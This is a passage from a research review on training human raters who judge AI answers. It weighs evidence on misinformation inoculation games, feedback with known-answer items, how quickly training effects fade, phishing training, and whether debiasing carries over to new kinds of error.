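Leder and colleagues, who include both designers of Bad News, responded by ending the game with an exercise that resembles training with known-answer items. In their first experiment, everyone rated a set of Twitter posts, played the game, rated a new set, and rated the original posts again a week later. Half of the participants received feedback on the new set. After rating each post, they chose which of the six techniques they thought it used, then learned whether it was real or fake, which technique it used, if any, and whether their rating had been on the correct side of the scale's midpoint.

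The researchers ran six experiments with different versions of the exercise.

| Experiment | Game | Participants | Random assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bad News | 191 | Yes |
| 2 | Bad News | 321 | Yes |
| 3 | Harmony Square | 559 | No |
| 4 | Bad News | 2,558 | No |
| 5 | Bad News | 419 | No |
| 6 | Bad News | 882 | No |

Harmony Square is a similar game in which the player disrupts a peaceful community during an election campaign.

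In the two randomised experiments, people who had received feedback identified both misinformation and real news better a week later than people who had only played the game. In the other four experiments, feedback also improved discernment, mainly because players recognised more of the real news. If the game alone makes people too suspicious, this is the improvement we would want.

The main measure in these experiments was the average rating of real news minus the average rating of misinformation. *How effective are interventions designed to help people detect misinformation?* (2024), the plan for a separate meta-analysis, cites work by other researchers showing that scores of this type are biased. Suppose, for example, that a reader giving yes-or-no verdicts believes 95% of true headlines and 71% of false ones, a gap of 24 percentage points. If the reader becomes more suspicious and believes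 80% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, the gap grows to 40 points. But d′ is about 1.1 in both cases, so the reader's discernment has not changed. Average ratings can mislead similarly when many ratings bunch near one end of the scale.

Leder and colleagues confirmed their results with signal detection theory, so this problem probably doesn't explain them. The lack of random assignment is more serious. In the last four experiments, the researchers compared people who played while the game included feedback with people who played while it didn't. If a school had sent its pupils to the site during one of those periods, for example, the two groups could have differed for reasons unrelated to feedback. Only 512 of the 4,930 participants took part in a randomised experiment.

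The comparison also shows only the value of the feedback, because both groups had played the game. A group that skipped the game and did only the exercise might have improved as much. Anyone designing a course for raters would want to know whether to spend time on the inoculation or go straight to known-answer items with explanations.

Feedback may also have helped people whom the game alone had not affected. Leder and colleagues point to an earlier study in which ratings varied twice as much among people who had played Bad News as in the control group. This suggests that the game affected some players strongly and others little. The benefit was more even when players received feedback.

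### What the larger analyses found

Lu and colleagues combined 42 studies of inoculation, with 42,530 participants in total. The table shows the average effects in standard deviations. The last column estimates what the average would be if it included studies that appear to be missing, such as unpublished ones with disappointing results.

| Outcome | Studies | Average effect | Adjusted for missing studies |
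|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in false information | 31 | −0.36 | −0.14 |
| Belief in true information | 26 | +0.20 | +0.04 |
| Discernment | 12 | +0.20 | No adjustment needed |

On average, inoculation did not reduce belief in true information, which is evidence that it does not always breed distrust. But after the adjustment, the first two effects shrink considerably and neither is statistically significant. The effect on discernment is small but holds up better. If scores follow a bell curve, the average inoculated person would score higher on discernment than about 58% of people without the training.

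Only 12 of the 42 studies contribute to the discernment result, and they come from five articles, at least three of which van der Linden and his collaborators wrote. These studies also relied on the difference between ratings of true and false items, which has the weakness described above. The average gain in discernment was only 0.09 in studies that tested people before and after the inoculation, compared with 0.26 in studies that tested them only afterwards. Lu and colleagues suspect that testing people only afterwards exaggerates the benefit.

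Issue-based inoculations increased belief in true information by 0.40 standard deviations, and technique-based ones by only 0.04. This difference is plausible because a refutation of a false claim usually includes the correct facts, while a lesson on emotional language does not tell people what is true. But the comparison is across studies, not between randomly assigned groups, and the largest gains were in studies of climate change, so the topic could explain part of the difference.

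Loughnan, van Stekelenburg and colleagues (2025) questioned the meta-analysis's methods in a letter to the journal, *Concerns Regarding the Methodology of a Psychological Inoculation Meta-Analysis on Misinformation*. In *Correction*, Lu, Hu and colleagues (2025) acknowledged that they had accepted quasi-experimental studies, which lack random assignment, as well as randomised trials. They also said they had asked the researchers behind four studies for missing statistics, received no reply and reconstructed the effects from what was available. They report that leaving out one quasi-experimental study made little difference to the averages.

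*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct reply to Modirrousta-Galian and Higham. It covers 33 inoculation experiments with 37,025 participants. Both games and videos improved discernment, and neither made people more suspicious or more trusting in general.

This is much more data than the five studies in the original critique, but it comes from people with a stake in the result, including van der Linden, one of the paper's authors. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, a newsletter article about the dispute, Stafford praises the team for sharing its data and code and for registering its plan in advance. He is more concerned that all 33 experiments were the group's own. If the group consistently chose false items with obvious signs of manipulation, participants could learn to spot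 those signs without becoming better at judging ordinary news. More experiments of the same kind would make the estimate more precise but not remove this flaw.

Stafford also cites an independent study by Hoes and colleagues, in which people became more sceptical without becoming more discerning. But according to *From emergence to amplification*, a review of research on health misinformation, that study tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation. The study therefore shows that well-meant warnings can have this side effect, but it does not directly test inoculation.

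A preprint by another team, *The Impact of Prebunking Interventions Against Misinformation on Discrimination Ability and Criterion*, reached the opposite conclusion from Simchon and colleagues. It reanalysed individual answers from 30 experiments with 30,530 people and found that inoculation and media literacy training made people stricter but no more discerning. Paying people for correct answers improved discernment without making them stricter.

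The preprint's total sample size overstates how much it can reveal about inoculation. According to its supplement, only 729 of the 19,260 people in the main analysis had received an inoculation, and an extended analysis included 2,711. The researchers also excluded people with missing data, counting a rating at the midpoint of a scale as missing, and lost about 28% of participants overall. Many of them were presumably unsure about some of the headlines, and training might well affect unsure people differently from confident ones.

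Pfänder and Altay (2025) presented early work on a meta-analysis in *Belief in & interventions against misinformation*. They concluded that it was not yet clear whether measures against misinformation help people tell true information from false or only make them more sceptical.

### A harder test in 12 countries

*Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues, 2023) tested six short texts on 6,816 people. Most participants read one of the texts and then 20 real tweets containing disinformation about climate science or climate policy. One comparison group saw only the tweets, and another saw neither the texts nor the tweets.

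Each text told readers what to remember when they saw misleading information. One described the scientific consensus, and another explained why climate scientists deserve trust. The others acknowledged the costs of climate policy, appealed to moral duty, asked readers to consider whether a statement was accurate, or encouraged positive feelings about climate action.

The tweets made people feel less positive about climate action (by 0.33 standard deviations) and made them worse at telling true climate statements from false ones (by 0.14). The texts offered almost no protection. Their effect on feelings about climate action was either absent or smaller than 0.20 standard deviations, the minimum the researchers had set.

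Five of the six texts made people more motivated to resist persuasion, but participants did not become much better at resisting it. In an exploratory analysis, most of the texts seemed to protect people against the first tweet, but that protection had mostly disappeared by the end of the series. A rater who grades answers all day is more like someone who has read 20 tweets than someone who has read one.

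Only the accuracy text improved people's ability to sort true statements from false ones, by about a third of a statement on average. The text was an instruction to ask oneself whether the information accurately described the state of climate science. It listed no signs of manipulation, so it was closer to a checking procedure than to a warning. This result fits the earlier evidence from rater training, but the effect was small and comes from one experiment, and similar prompts showed no significant benefit in the preprint on prebunking.

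The experiment is also a weak test of McGuire's theory. The texts gave people facts, advice or encouragement, but none refuted a misleading claim step by step, which Leder and colleagues consider essential. The result is stronger evidence against short reassuring messages than against full inoculation.

### Weighing the evidence

Inoculation probably improves discernment a little when the false items use techniques that people have just learned to recognise. Simchon and colleagues analysed the largest body of relevant data, using the method their critics had asked for. But most of the favourable evidence comes from one extended group of researchers, and the teams outside it have reported weaker or contrary results. An independent randomised trial with carefully matched headlines would be more useful than another meta-analysis of the existing studies.

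General suspicion seems to be a risk of inoculation but not an inevitable result, and it may depend partly on how researchers design their tests. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, suggests that scepticism can increase when a study contains more false items than true ones. People in such a study are right to expect more falsehoods, and the mix of known-answer items influenced Le's workers in a similar way. If the same thing happens in a course for raters, an organiser could mistake the effect of unbalanced examples for an effect of the inoculation.

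The feedback exercise is the most useful part of this research for rater training. It includes genuine items, so people learn when they have been too suspicious as well as too trusting. An organiser who uses inoculation should therefore follow it with a balanced set of known-answer items and explain the correct verdict on each. This makes sense even if the critics are right about the games, because it targets the excess suspicion that worries them.

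The harm from extra suspicion also depends on how suspicious people already are. Pfänder and Altay report that in 203 of 303 results from earlier research, people made more mistakes on true news than on false news. More doubt would do little to help readers like these, who already doubt too much. Raters may instead trust too much, since Wen's raters approved so many wrong answers. Making such raters stricter could help, but an organiser can do that more cheaply through instructions and pay than through a course.

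### From headlines to AI answers

Nearly all of this research uses short items, and many of the false ones contain a technique that people can recognise from the wording alone. A rater may instead face several paragraphs of calm, well-organised prose in which one date is wrong or one step of a proof does not follow, with nothing in the style to indicate the mistake.

The six techniques in Bad News hardly describe the answers that fooled Wen's raters, which relied on invented evidence rather than conspiracy theories or attacks on opponents. Impersonation comes closest, since inventing a quotation means falsely using somebody else's authority. But a rater who knows about impersonation still has to look up the quotation to know whether it is real.

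An answer can also use manipulative language and still be correct, or contain errors without using any. Suppose someone describes crushing chest pain and an AI model replies in alarming language, urging them to call an ambulance at once and think of their family. The reply plays on fear, but its advice is correct. Another model calculates the cost of a loan in a neutral tone and adds up the interest incorrectly. A rater who has learned to distrust emotional language might reject the first answer and approve the second.

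A calculation shows how quickly a useful cue can lose its value. Suppose that 90% of the false headlines in a test use one of the taught techniques, compared with 10% of the true ones. Someone who rejects every headline that uses a technique has

d′ = 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56,

which is excellent. Now suppose that 30% of wrong AI answers and 25% of right ones use such a technique. The same habit gives

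d′ = −0.52 − (−0.67) = 0.15,

which is barely better than guessing. This rater would approve 70% of the wrong answers and reject a quarter of the right ones. These percentages are invented, but an organiser could estimate the real ones by having experts mark the techniques in a sample of answers with known verdicts. If a technique is about as common in right answers as in wrong ones, there is no point in teaching raters to look for it.

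Participants in many of these experiments also answer a different question from raters. They rate how reliable or how manipulative an item seems, while a rater has to decide whether an answer is right. A true headline can be manipulative, so a participant who gives it a poor rating may be applying the lesson correctly. For a rater, the technique matters only if it points to an error. Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) note in *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed* that there is substantial evidence that inoculated people recognise techniques when researchers ask about them directly, but it is less clear that they notice them unprompted.

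Issue-based inoculation may suit some grading work better. If a model keeps making the same mistake, such as confusing two drugs with similar names, the organiser can show raters a weak version of the argument for it, refute it and explain the correct facts. Raters could then recognise the mistake even in a stronger argument. But the organiser has to find the mistake first, and the lesson would not help raters with unrelated errors.

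Technique-based inoculation could apply more broadly if the techniques came from AI errors instead of political propaganda. A lesson on invented evidence, for example, might begin with an obviously fake statistic and show how a rater looks for it in the passage and finds it isn't there. This refutation would demonstrate a check that also works on plausible statistics.

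## How long do the effects last?

Raters may grade answers for months after a course, but most experiments on rater training end much sooner. Cesare and Dickinson tested their students the day after training, and the doctors in Weitz's study scored videos four days after their workshop. Inoculation researchers have followed people for longer, usually a month and sometimes three. They found that much of the benefit can disappear within two weeks, though practice and short reminders slow the loss.

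### Text, game and video over a month

Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*, report five preregistered experiments with 11,759 participants in total. They tested a text, the game Bad News and a short video as training. Some participants received a booster eight or nine days later, which repeated the training or reminded them of it.

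The text explained the scientific consensus on climate change and prepared readers for claims that scientists disagree. Participants later saw a misleading petition that made such a claim, then estimated what percentage of climate scientists had concluded that humans are changing the climate. The correct answer is 97%. In the group that had not read the text, the petition lowered the average estimate from 84% to 80%. Among people who had just read the text, the average rose from 85% to 92%.

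The table shows the difference between trained and untrained people in standard deviations.

| Training | At once | After 8–9 days | After 29 days | After 29 days, with a booster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.74 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Game | 0.78 | 0.24 (not significant) | Not significant | Not significant |
| Video | 0.30 | Not tested | 0.23 | 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the booster |

If scores follow a bell curve, the average person who read the text scored higher than about 77% of untrained people immediately after reading it, 65% after 8 days and 61% after 29 days.

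The evidence that a booster helped readers of the text is weaker than the table suggests. The effect of 0.48 compares the booster group with people who had no training. When Maertens and colleagues compared the booster group with people who had read the text once, the difference was 0.19 and not statistically significant, so the second reading may have helped a little or not at all.

The text lost nearly half of its effect in the first 8 days and about a quarter of the remainder over the next three weeks. If it had faded by the same proportion every day, its size after t days would have been

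d(t) = 0.74 × e^(−λt),

where λ is the daily rate of loss. The drop to 0.38 after 8 days gives a λ of about 0.08, which would leave an effect of only 0.07 after 29 days. The measured effect was four times as large, so the loss seems to slow down, as forgetting usually does. But the 95% confidence interval for the 8-day effect runs from 0.21 to 0.56. If the true figure was 0.50, a constant rate would leave 0.18 after 29 days, which is well within the interval for that day. The experiment therefore can't settle the shape of the curve.

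The game's effect clearly shrank, but it may not have vanished. After 9 days it was 0.24, which was not significant but was almost as large as the text's significant effect after 29 days (0.28). The game experiment had only about 135 people in each group, compared with 260 in the text experiment, because more participants dropped out than the researchers had expected. Its 9-day result is compatible with anything from no effect to an effect of half a standard deviation.

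The three experiments also measured different things. The climate question had a single correct answer, and the text had covered that topic, so people could do well by remembering a fact. The game experiment mainly measured how unreliable people thought misleading posts were, so a player who had become suspicious of everything would have scored well. For the video experiment, the researchers wrote a manipulative and a neutral version of each news story and measured how differently people rated the two kinds. This measure is the closest of the three to discernment, although a manipulative story is not necessarily false.

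Maertens and colleagues suggest that the text's effect lasted longer because a specific fact is easier to remember than a general technique, and its relevance is easier to recognise. They cite an experiment by Basol and colleagues in which a text and a game both taught techniques, and the text's effect faded faster than the game's. If the explanation is right, the effect of teaching raters about one recurring mistake, such as confusing two drugs, should last longer than the effect of teaching them about invented evidence in general.

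### Forgetting or losing interest?

There are two main explanations for why inoculation wears off. In McGuire's original theory, the warning makes people feel threatened, which motivates them to prepare a defence. The effect should then last as long as the motivation does, and a good booster would renew the warning. The other explanation is that people forget the lesson, in which case a good booster would repeat it and a warning alone would do little.

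Some researchers had also proposed that inoculation becomes stronger over the first few days, while people think up counterarguments. Maertens and colleagues found instead that the effect weakened, mostly early on.

The last experiment was designed to separate memory from motivation. People watched a 30-second video about emotionally manipulative language, rated some posts, and watched a second video about nine days later. For the second video, one group saw a version with emotional music and a warning but no explanation. Another group saw the explanation again without the music or the warning. A third saw the original video again, and a fourth saw an unrelated one. After 29 days, everyone rated posts again, answered 12 questions about the training and said how motivated they were to resist misinformation.

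| Second video | Discernment, compared with no training | Memory, compared with no booster | Motivation, compared with no booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 0.23 | – | – |
| Warning only | 0.26 | 0.10 (not significant) | 0.02 (not significant) |
| Original video again | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.06 (not significant) |
| Explanation only | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 (not significant) |

The explanation-only video did best, with its group scoring about 0.30 points higher on discernment than the group with no booster. That gap is roughly three times the standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. An organiser with time for only one reminder should therefore use it to review the method rather than to warn raters that AI answers can mislead them.

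But these results fit the memory account less well than the researchers suggest. Seeing the original video again improved memory at least as much as the explanation-only video did, yet it hardly improved discernment. The game booster had similar results. Players who returned for a five-minute version remembered the lessons better than people who had played once (by 0.54 standard deviations), but the booster group's ratings of misleading posts did not differ significantly from those of people who had never played. Remembering a course's lessons may not be enough if people don't apply them.

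The experiment isn't a fair test of the motivation account either. The warning-only video was meant to raise motivation but didn't, so its failure doesn't show what would happen if motivation rose. None of the boosters for the text, the game or the video significantly increased motivation.

Maertens and colleagues also ran mediation analyses, which estimate how much of a treatment's effect passes through an intermediate variable. In its simplest form, the calculation is

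indirect effect = a × b,

where a is the effect of the training on memory, and b is the difference in discernment that goes with one extra point of memory among people who had the same training. If a course raises memory by two points, and each point goes with 0.1 more discernment, the analysis attributes 0.2 of the improvement to memory.

Memory predicted performance with the text, the game and the video. Motivation also predicted performance with the text, but with the game it predicted only how much people remembered. The researchers concluded that motivation helps people remember and that memory is then the main influence on performance.

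The researchers assigned the training at random, so they can measure a without bias. The estimate of b is weaker because they did not randomly assign who remembered the training. Attentive people may both remember a video well and read posts carefully, which would make b positive even if memory had no effect on anyone's judgment. The booster results are better evidence because the researchers assigned the boosters at random, but those results are mixed.

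### When the test is part of the training

The video's effect fell by only about a fifth in a month, which looks much better than the results for the text and the game, but an early test may have strengthened the lesson. Everyone in that experiment rated posts immediately after the first video, which gave them a chance to apply what they had just learned. In an earlier experiment in the same paper, separate groups took the test immediately and two weeks later, and the video's effect was no longer significant after two weeks.

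Capewell, Maertens and colleagues (2024), in *Misinformation Interventions Decay Rapidly Without an Immediate Post-Test*, examined this in two experiments with 503 and 673 people. In the first, some viewers of an inoculation video rated social media posts immediately and again 48 hours later, while others rated posts only after 48 hours. At 48 hours, viewers who had taken the immediate test were 0.42 standard deviations better than the control group at telling untrustworthy posts from neutral ones. For those who had not, the difference was 0.01. The results for a game were very similar, and the researchers found evidence that the immediate test worked by strengthening people's memory of the lesson.

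A study that tests everyone straight after the training therefore measures the combined effect of the training and the test. An evaluator who tested viewers straight after the video and again two days later would have reported a solid effect at two days. An organiser who relied on that report and showed raters the same video without testing them afterwards might have seen almost no effect.

An earlier paper, *Long-term effectiveness of inoculation against misinformation* (2021), shows the same problem over a longer period. In one experiment, people played either Bad News or Tetris and then rated headlines at regular intervals, and the benefit of Bad News remained stable for at least three months. In the next experiment, people took a test right after the game and another two months later, with none in between, and the effect was no longer significant at the second test.

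The average ratings are in Maertens, Roozenbeek and colleagues (2020), *Supplemental Materials for Long-Term Effectiveness of Inoculation Against Misinformation*. In the first experiment, Bad News players lowered their ratings of fake news by 0.53 points more than Tetris players did on the seven-point scale, both immediately after the game and at the last test. In the second experiment, the difference was 0.42 points immediately after the game and 0.15 after two months. About a third of the effect seems to have survived, but only 110 people completed the experiment, too few for the researchers to distinguish the remaining effect from chance.

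Repeated testing probably explains much of the difference, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the testing schedules. The two experiments recruited different people, and those in the second were mostly aged 18 to 24. The second experiment does show that one immediate test doesn't preserve the full effect for two months.

According to the supplement, Bad News players in both experiments also rated real news as about 0.4 points less reliable immediately after the game. In the second experiment, that drop had disappeared two months later, along with about half of the drop for fake news. Some of the effect that wore off may therefore have been general distrust, which raters are better off without. The researchers caution that they had too few real headlines to measure this reliably.

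Researchers can avoid the effect of repeated tests by testing each person only once. Maertens, Roozenbeek and van der Linden (2022), in *Reports on Task WP2.2 (inoculation and diffusion)*, used this design to study Bad Vaxx, a 15-minute game about misleading claims on vaccines. They randomly assigned each person a test day between 0 and 30 days after the game. The game's effect on discernment averaged 0.76 over the first ten days, 0.28 over the next ten and 0.31 over the last ten. Only the first was significant.

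Bad Vaxx players practised immediately, in a feedback exercise at the end of the game, but the effect still seems to have faded. The estimates are rough, though. The reported final sample was 3,805, but the statistics for the first ten days imply a comparison of only about 46 people. Among people who played the game again around day ten, the effect was 0.43 in the following ten days and 1.13 in the last ten. The second figure is implausibly large, with a confidence interval from 0.34 to 1.93.

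Readers of the climate text kept about half of their benefit for 8 days without an immediate test. Capewell and colleagues' conclusion that a lesson's effect lasts only if people rehearse and apply it is therefore too strong as a general rule. It may hold more for techniques, which people have to practise recognising, than for facts.

Working raters may be better placed than most people in these experiments, because they can apply a lesson as soon as they return to work. Organisers should therefore schedule the course just before a grading session. The practice also needs feedback, because a rater who keeps approving persuasive errors without being corrected is practising the mistake. Leder and colleagues cite a 2014 meta-analysis by Rowland, which found that testing improves learning more when people see the correct answers afterwards.

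### Judgment can slip during the work itself

The benefit of training can also fade as people judge more items, however recently they were trained. This happened with Hettiachchi's photograph labellers and Spampatti's tweet readers. Participants in the video experiment rated only ten posts at a time, so they may have judged less in a month than a grader does in a day.

Raters who lose accuracy during a shift need a different remedy from raters who forget their training over weeks. A tired rater may remember the checking procedure but skip it, so another lesson won't help much. A break or a known-answer item with feedback might.

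Raters can also gradually become stricter or more lenient without forgetting any of their training. If a whole team becomes more lenient, the organiser can detect the change only by checking its ratings against a fixed reference, such as the recurring comparison that Stiennon and colleagues used.

### What phishing training adds

Employers have studied a similar problem with phishing, in which fraudulent emails trick people into clicking a link or giving away a password. Like a rater, an employee has to notice a deceptive item among many genuine ones.

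Reinheimer, Aldag and colleagues, in *An investigation of phishing awareness and education over time*, followed a training programme at a German public-sector organisation with 409 employees. After four months, employees still performed significantly better than before the programme, but after six months they no longer did. The improvement lasted far longer than most of the inoculation effects. It may have shrunk gradually until it was too small to detect, rather than ending abruptly between the two tests.

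A much larger experiment found that training had little benefit to begin with. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the compulsory annual course were not significantly less likely to fall for the emails. If the course had worked but its effect had faded, recent trainees should have done better than people who had taken it many months earlier. Repeating the course more often is unlikely to help, because it had no visible effect even soon after people took it.

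Ho and colleagues also tested embedded training, which shows employees a lesson immediately after they click on a simulated phishing link. According to Expert Insights' *Phishing Training Falls Short*, a trade report on the study, training reduced phishing rates by only 1.7%. The University of Chicago's *New study reveals gaps in common types of cybersecurity training* reports that many employees spent less than a minute on the training page and a significant portion closed it at once. To encourage raters to read their feedback, an organiser of rater training could pay them for the time and ask them to correct their verdict before they continue.

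*Content, Nudges and Incentives* (Lain, 2024) found that embedded phishing training works mainly by periodically reminding employees of the threat. Employees rarely read the material, and delaying it until they had more time worked just as well as showing it immediately. Rewards did not make them more careful. Lain concludes that even the employees who fall for phishing most often do so more from inattention than from lack of knowledge.

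This seems to contradict the video experiment, in which a reminder of the threat had no effect but a reminder of the lesson helped. The two groups may have needed different kinds of help. Most office workers already know not to trust a strange link, so they benefit from a prompt to look. Viewers of the video had learned a new distinction only nine days earlier and needed to hear it again. An organiser can find out which kind raters need by asking some who approved a wrong answer to check it again, without further instruction. A prompt may be enough for those who now find the mistake, but those who carry out the check and still miss it need teaching.

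Click rates on fraudulent links have the same weakness as false approval rates, since they can fall just because people have become suspicious of every email.

### Choosing a refresher interval

For raters, these results could justify practice with feedback on the day of the course, a short refresher about ten days later, and further refreshers roughly once a month. The ten-day refresher has the most support, because much of the effect of the text and the game had faded by then and the explanation-only video worked at about that point. The monthly interval is a guess, because the booster experiments stopped after about 30 days and gave each person only one booster. They can't show whether a second or third would help, or whether raters eventually need fewer.

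Even the ten-day figure is uncertain. Maertens and colleagues gave all their boosters at about the same time and did not compare ten days with five or twenty. Their participants were judging climate claims and social media posts, and those who stayed for the full month may have been more conscientious than average. In the video experiment, 60% of the people who took the first test were missing from the final analysis. The phishing results suggest the interval could be much longer, perhaps four months, if the original course is thorough and raters use its lessons every day.

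It makes sense to start with frequent refreshers because they take little time. Ten minutes a month is less than 0.2% of the working time of someone who grades for 100 hours a month. The refresher should go through the checking procedure on a new wrong answer and a new correct one.

The organiser can then adjust the interval by tracking false approvals on hidden known-answer items. Suppose 50 raters each judge ten wrong answers a month and approve 30% of them. With 500 verdicts, chance would typically move the monthly figure by about two percentage points, so a rise to 40% would be a clear sign that the group needs a refresher sooner. Ten items are too few to judge one rater this way. The items also have to be equally hard from month to month, or a difficult batch will look like forgetting.

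## Does training carry over to errors that were not in it?

Refreshers help raters remember what a course taught, but raters will also meet errors it never covered. Psychologists call it transfer when training improves performance on something the trainees did not practise. Transfer tends to be harder the more the new task differs from the old one. For example, a course that teaches raters to catch invented statistics in answers about history will probably help them less with other kinds of error or other subjects.

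| What changes after the course | Example |
|---|---|
| Only the items | An invented statistic in another history answer |
| The technique | A genuine quotation taken out of context |
| The subject | An invented statistic in a medical answer |
| The setting | Ordinary paid work, with a time limit and no reminder of the course |
| The source adapts | A newer model, which its developer trained on the verdicts of raters who took the course |

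Several of these changes can happen at once. A rater who takes the course on Monday and grades medical answers on Friday faces a new subject in a new setting.

In most of the successful training described in earlier sections, people only had to apply what they had learned to new items. Gorman's students rated new videos and Doroudi's workers answered new questions, but the videos and questions closely resembled the training examples.

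### New liars, same task

Lie detection studies test this shortest kind of transfer. Trainees learn some signs of lying or honesty, then judge statements by strangers who are trying to be convincing. Untrained people are right only about 54% of the time, and guessing would give 50%, so there is plenty of room for improvement.

Hauch, Sporer and colleagues (2016), in *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?*, combined 30 studies that compared trained people with a control group. Training raised overall accuracy by 0.33 standard deviations. In the 11 studies that reported lies and true statements separately, training improved accuracy at spotting lies by 0.42 standard deviations, but accuracy at recognising true statements by only 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

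On average, the training did not make people mistake more true statements for lies, so they seem to have gained some discernment and not just become more suspicious. But results varied widely across the eleven studies. Trained people became significantly better at recognising the truth in six and significantly worse in three.

Training on the content of a statement, such as whether it was detailed and logically structured, improved accuracy at detecting lies by 0.65 standard deviations. Training on body language and tone of voice improved it by 0.28, probably because liars and honest people differ so little in how they move and sound. In *A test of the micro-expressions training tool*, Jordan, Brimbal and colleagues randomly assigned 90 people to learn to read fleeting facial expressions, take a bogus course or have no training. All three groups then judged videos of people lying or telling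 the truth, and the group that had studied facial expressions did no better than the other two.

Because raters see only text, the advantage of content training is encouraging. But some of the signs those courses teach would be useless for judging an AI model's answers. People telling the truth tend to give more detail, correct themselves and admit that they have forgotten something. A language model can do all of this as easily in a wrong answer as in a right one.

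### Kinds of error the course left out

Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues (2015), in *Debiasing Decisions*, tested whether training reduces common biases in judgment. In their first experiment, they randomly assigned people to play a detective game for about an hour or watch a 30-minute video. Both covered confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. In grading, this bias may lead a rater who finds an answer convincing to search the passage only for lines that agree with it.

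The game taught three of the six types of problem that the researchers used to measure confirmation bias. Immediately after playing, players had improved by 0.78 standard deviations on the taught types and 0.79 on the untaught types. Eight weeks later, the gains were 0.24 on the taught types and 0.65 on the untaught types. Players had apparently learned something that applied beyond the examples in the game.

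The experiment had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from taking similar tests three times. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, describe another experiment in which people who had watched an unrelated video also became less biased over eight weeks, though not as much as people who had played games like this one.

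It is also unclear which problems the game taught. Morewedge and colleagues count the psychologist Peter Wason's 1968 puzzle, in which people choose which cards to turn over to test a rule, as untaught. But *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019), a later paper on the same game, lists it among the three problems the game taught. If the later paper is right, some of the improvement on "untaught" problems was not transfer.

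All six types also involve the same bias. Moving between them is like a rater moving from invented statistics to invented quotations, since looking things up would expose both. Finding a faulty step in a proof would require a different kind of check.

Inoculation researchers call a similar effect cross-protection, where a lesson about one topic also protects people's views on a related one. Broader protection may not last as long. *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier findings that lessons on a single technique are easier to remember and so last longer than lessons on several, but protect against less.

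### A new subject in a new setting

Skill in one subject often fails to carry over to another. Morewedge and colleagues give the example of weather forecasters. Their confidence closely matches their accuracy when they predict rain, but they are overconfident about general knowledge. A rater who has learned to judge history answers with appropriate confidence could still be overconfident about chemistry.

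Sellier and colleagues ran the most demanding test of transfer. They offered the detective game to graduate business students at HEC Paris, who signed up for sessions on different days. In one of their ordinary classes, the students had to solve a case about a car-racing team. Only some of them had played the game by then, and nobody told them the case and the game were connected.

Each student had to decide whether the team should race or withdraw. The possible winnings justified racing if engine failure was unlikely, but the day was cold, and the data showed that failure in such weather was almost certain. To see this, students had to compare a graph of races with engine failures to a graph of races without any. The first graph alone seemed to show no clear link with temperature, so a student inclined to race could easily look no further.

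Of the 108 students who had not yet played the game, 72.2% wrongly chose to race, compared with 58.8% of the 182 who had. Training therefore lowered the share of wrong decisions by 13.4 percentage points, a relative drop of about 19%. The paper's abstract gives 29%, which does not match these shares. Students who had played more than six weeks earlier did not do significantly worse than those who had played within the previous 11 days, but there were only 57 of them, too few to rule out a moderate decline in performance.

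The students chose their own training dates, so those who signed up early might already have been better decision-makers, and they did score higher on a short test of reflective thinking. Sellier and colleagues therefore looked only at the 94 students who had played within three days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. The gap in this group was larger. Of those who had already played, 48.0% chose to race, compared with 72.7% of those who had not. Early sign-up by better students therefore probably doesn't explain the result.

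Another weakness of the experiment is that it used only one case, in which the cautious choice was the right one. If the game had only made students more wary of risk, more of them would have withdrawn without understanding the data any better. A second case in which the data favoured racing would have distinguished greater caution from better reasoning. Sellier and colleagues conclude from the students' written justifications that trained students were less inclined to look for confirming evidence. But anyone who has decided to withdraw will naturally list fewer reasons to race when justifying that decision.

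Korteling and colleagues are much more sceptical about such training. They distinguish near transfer, such as better scores on similar test questions, from real transfer, which researchers have to measure in realistic conditions without the trainees knowing. Of 52 papers, they found only 12 that properly tested either real transfer or whether effects lasted at least two weeks. Only the racing study tested real transfer. They do not consider its effect substantial, and suggest that students may have learned a "trick", such as looking for evidence against a hypothesis, without changing their underlying way of thinking.

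One study without random assignment is thin evidence. But rater training doesn't need to change how people think in general. It is enough if raters learn to look for the line in the passage that would prove an answer wrong, and remember to do so at work.

Other reviews give reasons for modest expectations. Tangen, Saeri and colleagues found 54 randomised trials of training against bias in educational settings. The average improvement across the 41 trials in their main analysis was 0.26 standard deviations, which would put the average trained person ahead of about 60% of untrained people. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* (2018) lists transfer to real-life settings among the field's main unsolved problems. CREST's *what reduces implicit bias in high stakes professional judgement*, a summary of 38 studies by a British centre for security research, reports that anti-bias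 training may raise awareness but does not consistently make decisions fairer.

Teaching with examples from several subjects may help training carry over. Korteling and colleagues describe an experiment by Aczel and colleagues in which some people learned definitions of biases and ways to counter them, while others practised recognising the same bias in different situations. Four weeks later, the second method had improved decisions on a group of four statistical biases. Among people who had studied those biases, 58% of those who had practised comparing situations said the training had changed at least one of their decisions, compared with 32% of those who had learned definitions. People's memories of their own decisions are weak evidence, and the method did not help with other biases.

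### Videos on YouTube and Instagram

Researchers have tested inoculation on social media, among people browsing as usual. Van der Linden and colleagues describe a randomised study by Roozenbeek and colleagues (2022), which showed short videos about manipulation techniques in YouTube's advertising slots. Within 24 hours, users saw a quiz question about the technique. Those who had seen a video recognised the technique about 5% to 10% more often than the control group.

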